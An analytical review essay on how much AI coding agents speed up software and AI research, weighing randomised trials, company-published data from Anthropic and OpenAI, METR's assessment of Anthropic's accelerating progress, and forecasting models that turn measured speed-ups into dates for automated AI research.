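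Some researchers replace the control group with an estimate. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the tasks recorded in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. Comparing these estimates with the time the staff spent gave time savings factors between 1.5 and 13. That range is too wide to be much use, and the figures cover only tasks that staff had already chosen to do with AI.

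*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a more systematic version. Engineers would do the same 50 or so tasks with each new model, and researchers would compare their times with estimates for an engineer working without AI in 2022. At an hour per task, this would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that for specialists in fields such as AI research. Even if the 2022 estimates were all wrong by a factor of two, comparisons between models would still be valid.

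On 30 November 2026, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot that compared two AI models directly. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

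Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, so it avoids the problem that spoiled the second trial. But 1.8 is the speedup from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, not the total speedup from AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast on this task. Measuring the total speedup would still require testing people without AI.

The task also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can time the script after every change. The 1.8 figure doesn't mean the final scripts were 1.8 times better, because each further gain in speed is usually harder to find. Because the pilot counts active human time, a model that works alone for longer can look faster even if the job takes just as long from start to finish.

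On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, a US export control directive cut off all access to it for 19 days, which made it possible to compare models on people's ordinary work. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers on GitHub who lost access. Most of them switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua compared the 297 with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. He estimated that having Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes that developers merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

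The paper's title is stronger than this result justifies, because about 93% of these developers' changes were already being merged within a week and that share could hardly have risen. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developer who wrote the change had also merged it 95% of the time, so a merge often meant only that the developer was satisfied with it.

Hua's count of merged changes is a better test. In the week after a model upgrade, developers who switched merged 2.4% more changes than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%), so a large jump in the number of changes is unlikely. But a developer with a better model might attempt bigger or harder changes, and each of those still counts as one, so METR's 1.8 and Hua's 2.4% could both be right.

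### From faster tasks to faster projects

Even a perfect measurement of how much AI speeds up tasks would not measure how much it speeds up whole projects. METR (2026) gives a formula for researchers who divide their time between coding and other work. If coding took half their time and AI made it 1.8 times as fast, their total output would be about 1.3 times as high when extra code can't make up for a lack of the other work, and 1.4 times as high when it can do so fairly easily.

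One of the few randomised trials to follow whole projects studied social scientists, not engineers. In March 2026 Anthropic recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had submitted or posted no more papers.

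Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so more papers may follow. The control group was also free to use AI. A quarter of that group used it to clean data, compared with 34% of the people given Claude Code, and such a small difference in use could produce only a small difference in output. Even so, Anthropic sells Claude Code and had reason to hope for more papers, which makes the result more credible.

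The same study shows why random assignment was necessary. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own initiative were producing more research than those who hadn't. Without the trial, readers could easily have credited AI with all of that difference.

At software companies, some of the time AI saves on writing code goes into reviewing it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise as much. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. The companies chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the study covers far more engineers than any trial has.

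Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or things related to it. A single study typically used five. Averaging a 19% increase in time per issue with a 26% increase in completed tasks would be meaningless because they measure different things.

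To measure the effect on engineering projects directly, a company would have to assign whole projects at random to teams with better or worse AI, then follow each project until customers had used the result for a few months. Few companies have enough similar projects to try this, and the models would be out of date by the time the experiment ended.

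## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies have records that outside researchers could not collect, such as the tasks their staff gave to agents and the test scores of unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published some of this data, but the figures people quote most are the weakest evidence.

### Counting code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that spread widely in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging by May, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

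The first figure shows only who typed the code. Suppose an engineer at the payments company spends a day getting the accountants to agree on a refund rule, and an agent then takes two minutes to write the 200 lines that apply it. AI wrote all the code, but the job still took a day. AI's share can also rise without anyone having less work to do. If engineers keep writing 1,000 lines a week and agents add 4,000, AI's share is 80%.

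If Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times everything they used to ship. It seems unlikely that they write more code by hand than before, and the essay quotes one employee who had written none for about five months. The footnotes give a likelier explanation, which is that the 20% includes some code that Claude wrote but Anthropic's system did not credit to it, as well as files that other programs generated automatically.

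Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In an analysis METR published in July, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the true gain. His simplest model multiplies a researcher's output by M^β, where M is how many times more code is produced and β is the share of time that coding used to take. If M is 8 and β is one half, researchers become about 2.8 times as productive.

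That calculation treats a line of AI code as equal to a line of human code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per issue when they could use AI. If Claude is equally wordy, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4, and the gain in output to about 2.1. Some of the extra code is also barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have had agents redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand.

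Wordiness cannot explain the whole increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. Kwa doubts that Claude became much wordier in those months. His central guess is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, a large gain but less than a third of the eightfold figure for code.

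### Asking the staff, and asking Claude

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes work they did only because AI made it easy. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

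In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had criticized an earlier survey of this kind for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR found serious anomalies in only 3% of responses to its own survey of technical workers, but people can answer consistently and still all err in the same direction.

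According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally estimating their uplift at about 12 times by November. Uplift may well have risen a lot since March, but a poll and informal remarks are too different to establish a trend, and neither includes a measurement of the same people working without AI.

Anthropic also used Claude to judge Claude's work sessions. In the essay, a session succeeds if the judge decides that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. The judge could be too generous, but a constant bias would not by itself produce a rise that large. Changes in what people ask for can also move the rate in the short term, according to the essay.

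Another Anthropic test shows how much the choice of cases matters. Its researchers found 129 moments when a colleague had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Anthropic then tried 127 moments when the human's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If half of a researcher's decisions were of each kind, the model would win about 42% of them. Anthropic says the first set is not a fair contest between people and models, and uses it to compare models with one another. It works well for that, since Opus 4.5 had scored 51% on the same moments.

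The essay uses the word "superhuman" once, about making a small training program run faster. Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gap is large, but the baseline is a skilled person's working day, not the best specialist's best effort. A footnote adds that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, so the result does not mean that real training runs will become 52 times as fast.

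### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These figures describe parts of the work. To find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster overall, METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes it in detail. The team held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI usage. They did not try the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), never asked to.

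METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one line to model scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the scores since, then compared the slopes. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

| Estimate | Speed relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
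|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The second row matters more than the confidence interval, because the interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after an analyst has chosen a method. At 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. The AECI also has the same problem of unequal steps that Gregory Lewis raised about the public index, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

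METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would not mean that 1.9 is too high but would make Anthropic's scores hard to compare with other developers' scores.

METR then guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would then have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain and applies it only to the present. It thinks other causes probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

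The assessment is weaker evidence that AI could replace researchers. METR reports that AI working alone cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". In addition, the acceleration is for well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely it tracks general ability.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping competitors move faster. METR could still describe the kinds of evidence removed, which include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability Anthropic gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

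Readers can therefore see the AECI trend but cannot check whether the other evidence agrees with it. They also cannot check the 80%, because METR's reasons for it are redacted. The same is true of METR's conclusion that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) singles out that conclusion as significant.

The published excerpts show that Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what caused the current acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, points out that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. The published text gives another researcher's favoured interpretation only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". METR saw the redacted text and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which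 is some evidence for that conclusion, but readers can't check the text themselves.

How far METR can be trusted depends partly on its incentives. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. METR also disclosed that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, which an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic might have left out.

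### A jump or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a new and larger family of models, and some people think it explains most of the change in slope. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. An unusually large model brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later, and a company can't keep making jumps of that size. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation. Mythos Preview scored almost six points above the old AECI trend, worth about five months of progress at the old rate, whereas the smaller Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above it.

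METR says that a single jump in scores does not fit the data on its own. Such a jump would make a line fitted through the scores steeper even if progress was equally fast before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the scores of public models alone are compatible with a single jump, but those of Anthropic's unreleased models are not, because they keep rising faster than the old trend. METR also says it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

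dprkay accepts that a jump alone fails, but finds that the data fit quite well with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the old one afterwards. The good fit is weak evidence, since a model with an extra jump in it can hardly fit worse than one without. But the idea is plausible, because larger models usually are better, and 1.63 lies inside METR's interval. dprkay's own conclusion is that progress is now about twice as fast but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. The dispute is therefore about how large the acceleration is and when it began. It matters most to anyone extrapolating, who should not expect a one-time jump to repeat.

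A different objection is that the steeper slope is real but has another cause. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which dates from 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's models went through the same change a year earlier. Their scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models show no change at that time but a similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later.

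METR's statement about computing power does not fully answer this, because a company could get more out of reinforcement learning by improving its methods or by moving computing power from other kinds of training. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025. It disagrees with nostalgebraist about what has kept progress fast since then, but its evidence on that question is redacted. On nostalgebraist's reading of the public scores, OpenAI has sped up only once. OpenAI's researchers use agents throughout the day, so if agents are now doubling the pace of research, OpenAI should be speeding up a second time. The public scores could miss a second speedup if it appears only in unreleased models, as happened at Anthropic.

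### The tasks that researchers hand to AI

In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that the pace of progress probably wouldn't rise as much as the amount of code and experiments, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

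A November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covered spending on agents, how researchers divide their time, experiments, and the company's own version of the ECI. Udinmwen (2026) reports the agents' success rates from that sequel in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

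These results are hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of "intern", because an employer would not say an intern could do jobs lasting several days if they failed half of the jobs lasting an afternoon. OpenAI's definition requires only that the system can do some such tasks, so both reports can be true under it. The variation between kinds of task is the more useful finding, and a single average would hide it. Checking a training run means watching for known signs of trouble, while inference code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system.

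Naam used these data, together with figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, to test extrapolations from METR's chart. He compared horizons at 80% success, converting ECI benchmark scores into expected horizons on METR's tasks. He also included *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research. The table shows Naam's figures for how many times longer each projected horizon is than the companies' internal ones.

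| Projected 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| From the ECI score of the same model | 33 times | 41 times |
| From the best ECI score on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the second row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The first row then implies projections of six to seven hours for the same models.

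### Whether the gap is real

Only the first row compares similar models, so 33 and 41 are the figures to use. The ratios in the second row are about four times larger because they compare the best model in existence with the ones that OpenAI and Google had measured. Even 33 and 41 were converted from index scores rather than taken from horizons that METR measured. Horizons grow exponentially as index scores rise linearly, so a small error in the score becomes a large one in hours.

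The tasks differ much more. METR's are tidy and fully specified, while OpenAI's researchers hand over whatever they need done. The task lengths may not be comparable either, because METR measures how long newcomers take. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own staff would take, a 12-minute job at OpenAI might take a newcomer an hour.

The standard of success is also different. OpenAI's 46% counts only tasks that agents finished on their own. If a researcher gives an agent a three-hour job, corrects it once and gets a good result, the agent has failed by that standard, even though it saved the researcher most of an afternoon.

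An 80% horizon also drops sharply when agents fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password or a request that only its author understands. Suppose a model has an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours on METR's tasks and a success curve as steep as GPT-5's. If 10% of real tasks are impossible for such reasons, its 80% horizon falls to under three hours. At 15% it is a little over an hour, and at 19% about ten minutes. At 20% the model has no 80% horizon, because it fails a fifth of even the shortest tasks. Naam's critics have also raised the problem of impossible tasks, and he replies in an addendum.

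Hopeless tasks could therefore produce the whole gap at 80% success, but that explanation doesn't fit the rest of OpenAI's data. With 19% of tasks hopeless, the same model should still complete about 72% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents complete only 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. That result suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, compared with a projection of about 36 hours. The gap at 50% success would be roughly fifteenfold, smaller than Naam's figure but far too large to dismiss.

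Naam is right that nobody should read a number of hours off METR's chart and expect to delegate jobs of that length. But the comparison doesn't support his title's claim that the charts are wrong, because METR's chart describes METR's tasks. Short internal horizons also don't contradict METR's assessment of Anthropic, because agents that fail often can still speed up research a great deal if people notice the failures quickly and can try again with little effort.

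Naam's point about growth is harder to answer. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the projections. If internal tasks were harder than METR's by a fixed factor, the two horizons would still grow at the same rate. Researchers may be giving agents harder work as models improve, and OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. If so, the internal horizon understates how much the models have improved. OpenAI could test this by rerunning a fixed sample of its June tasks with each new model.

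### What companies gain from publishing

Company data cover things that no other evidence does. METR could see that progress had continued after Mythos only because Anthropic showed it the scores of unreleased models, and OpenAI's figures include ordinary failures that would be left out of a demonstration. But the companies decide what to measure and what to release, and they have money at stake.

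Anthropic published its June essay while preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at almost $1 trillion at the time. The essay's claim that AI may soon build itself can attract investors, even though the essay also argued that the world should be able to slow AI down. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who saw in the essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

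A company can also have reasons to play its progress down. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of 2 would have met the company's own formal threshold. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

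By early November, Anthropic had written in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors can sue over risks that such a filing leaves out, so Anthropic had a reason to mention the threshold early. The public statement in August and the November filing may describe much the same pace of progress to different audiences.

OpenAI's failure rates deserve more trust than its announcement of a research intern, because reporting that its coding agents fail three quarters of complex coding tasks does not help OpenAI sell them. But OpenAI presented the failure rates with the message that humans are still central to AI development, which is convenient for a company facing calls for regulation.

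## Models that turn a measured speed-up into a takeoff date

In November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic had been improving its models about 1.9 times as fast over the past year. Within days, forecasters had used it to calculate when AI would take over AI research, and most of their dates fell in 2027. Their calculations also required a model of how research works, and the dates depend on that model at least as much as on METR's figure.

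Faster engineering alone is not enough to cause a takeoff. Suppose a team at an AI company can code one experiment a day and has enough chips to run two. If an agent lets the team code ten a day, it can run only two of them. Picking the two most promising would help, but that takes research judgment rather than coding speed. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, so next year's experiments will probably yield less than this year's.

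### How much faster researchers must work

Cotra works backwards, asking how much AI must be speeding up the researchers at Anthropic if it has doubled the pace of progress there.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Let s be the share of progress that normally comes from algorithms, and m the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up:

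overall speed-up = s × m + (1 − s)

For a doubling, m is 2.5 if s is two-thirds and 3 if s is a half. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but uses the wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Algorithmic progress in turn needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for inputs that can partly replace each other:

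m = L^a × E^(1 − a)

L is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour, E is the factor by which computing power for experiments exceeds its old trend, and a is the weight on labour. Cotra sets a to one half and E to 1, so L is m squared, which gives 4 to 9.

The answer depends heavily on the weight. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April, gives 0.55 as its preferred value but describes 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The table shows the labour speed-up each weight requires.

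| Weight on labour (a) | Algorithms 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

Forecasters' estimates of the speed-up needed to double overall progress vary almost as widely. Redwood Research's estimate is 5.3 times, and it puts the AI Futures Model's at about 8. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa guessed that about 3.5 would double "overall R&D uplift", which matches Redwood's formula exactly if he meant algorithmic progress alone. Anthropic said in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 times, since its staff had reported a fourfold uplift. Redwood finds this very hard to believe. With its preferred weight, researchers working 40 times as fast would make overall progress more than five times as fast, and even with a weight of 0.3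 they would more than double it. Anthropic's statement makes more sense if the staff's "fourfold" overstated the true speed-up, as Redwood thinks it did.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and further improvements get harder in the same proportion. A company that makes algorithmic progress at double speed for six months gets half a year ahead. Its algorithms are then 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been, so each new improvement takes 1.7 times the effort. With equal weights, labour has to rise by another factor of 1.7 squared, or 3. Maintaining double speed therefore requires a twelvefold uplift, up from fourfold at the start.

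Cotra's own estimate is about tenfold, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. At triple speed, six months would raise the required uplift from 9 to 81, making my example's assumptions much harder to satisfy.

That is far above anything Anthropic's staff report, so either algorithmic progress has sped up by less than that, the speed-up is more recent, or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly.

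Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Redwood calls this serial labour acceleration, and considers it worth much more than having ten times as many staff, who would have to coordinate. Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. But people who say "12 times" may mean something else, such as how much slower this week's tasks would be without AI. In April, when staff reported a fourfold uplift in the survey, Redwood's best guess for the serial figure was 1.55.

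The result also depends on how much of the speed-up comes from AI. If AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, the equal-weight formula gives a labour uplift of about 4 before diminishing returns. If AI alone makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, the uplift is about 2.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that E is 1. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If labour and experimental compute both rise 2.5 times, algorithmic progress also rises 2.5 times, and no squaring is needed. Tadepalli calculates that AI would then account for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experimental compute is separate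 from training compute.

This is a good reason to expect extra experimental compute, but it doesn't measure how much Anthropic added. Even if AI caused the purchases by making them worthwhile, the difference matters for forecasting, because a company can run short of money or chips.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

Cotra's calculation describes the present, so forecasters who want a takeoff date also have to predict how the uplift will change as models improve. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets out the AI Futures Project's answer in three stages.

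In the first stage, AI automates coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as models improve, and faster coding speeds up research. By default the curve levels off at 105%, not 100%, so that AI can eventually do every coding task. This stage ends with the Automated Coder.

In the second stage, AI automates what the Project calls research taste, the judgment about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Better taste gets more progress out of the same chips, so it partly makes up for a shortage of computing power. In August, Lifland's median estimate was that the best researcher's taste is about four times as valuable as the median researcher's.

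In the third stage, AI with better taste than any human improves the algorithms, and better algorithms improve its taste. Progress accelerates if these gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and slows down otherwise. Since August the takeoff model has also included the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from a new algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

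People who use the same model can still disagree by years. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave overall forecasts that combined the model's output with their own judgment. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

### How one parameter moves the date by 21 years

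The original version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could automate coding. One parameter determines whether each doubling of the horizon takes less progress than the one before. Changing this parameter could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to Kwa's February 2026 METR note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

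A small difference matters this much because it compounds. If every doubling takes four months, 20 doublings take 80 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, 20 doublings take 35 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Yet the first four doublings would take 4, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9 months, which is hard to distinguish from a constant four months with measurements as uncertain as METR's.

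The simplest version of the coding-uplift method that Lifland and colleagues now prefer assumes that uplift minus one, the part AI adds, grows exponentially. If uplift is u today, the added part doubles every d months, and the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, then:

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, which together give 21 months, or May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, close to METR's result for the developers who returned for its second trial, moves the date to May 2029. Starting from the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's survey, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, moves it to May 2027. This two-year range is still wide, but much narrower than 21 years. The estimates are weak because nobody has measured today's uplift well.

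Kwa responded to the same problem by building a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its main equation is:

rate of software progress = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here L is human labour, C is computing power and S is software efficiency. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. AI can do a fraction f of the research tasks, so people concentrate on the rest. When f is 90%, they can put ten times as much labour into each remaining task.

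Kwa made several conservative choices. In his model, f approaches 100% but never reaches it, more work on one task can't make up for too little on another, and AI has no separate research taste. He estimates that going from 50% to 73% automation requires a 4.5- to 67-fold gain in effective compute (software efficiency multiplied by computing power). At the growth rates he assumes for early 2026, that would take 7 to 20 months.

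The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and in most simulations research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. The date depends most on β and on how slowly capability gains turn into automation. The weight on labour matters much less than in Cotra's calculation, because computing power is growing quickly too.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His model shows that such a forecast doesn't require full automation or an explosive feedback loop. But he describes its inputs as educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking around, so it isn't an independent check on those models. He also doubts that anyone can test it on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

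### Five routes to a date

METR's Anthropic assessment surprised the AI Futures Project. Even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI speed-up as large as the 1.7-fold that METR's figures imply. Lifland and colleagues responded with several simpler methods for estimating when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, and with a filtered version of the old model.

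| Method | What it extends | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The rising amount of uplift that each point brings | July or December 2027 |
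| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only those simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

They also cite a toy model by Tom Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away. The model assumes that a self-sustaining software takeoff will happen, so it can't be evidence for one.

The methods in the first three rows leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they are cautious in that respect. The dates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and on reports from inside Anthropic. If those figures are too high, most of the dates are too early.

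Keeping only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up also treats that figure as certain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, so simulations with slower progress should have kept some weight. And when a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked into why it had failed and reached no strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

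In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the step beyond SAR. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, but people who expect slower progress often think the difficulty lies elsewhere, for example in collecting data from other fields. People who held that view in October therefore had no reason to abandon it in November.

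### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

The strongest economic case against an imminent takeoff accepts that AI is speeding up research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model that depends on the strength of the feedback loop, k, which is the product of three quantities:

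k = return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They estimate that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. So k can exceed 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

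Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no measurable uplift. If uplift has since reached fourfold, as Anthropic's survey found, each point has raised it by about 9%, which makes k about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and add that researchers' labour is only part of research effort.

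A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. In these equations, if outside inputs grow steadily and k stays constant, algorithmic progress eventually runs 1/(1 − k) times as fast as it would without the loop, which is twice as fast when k is 0.5 and 2.5 times as fast when k is 0.6. So Anthropic could have doubled its pace while still far from a self-sustaining takeoff.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Redwood's April guess of a 1.55-fold uplift leads to about the same range. Spread over 16 points, that uplift is less than 3% per point, which is about a fifth of the threshold, or about a tenth if labour is given a weight of 0.55. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is therefore about how far to believe Anthropic's staff.

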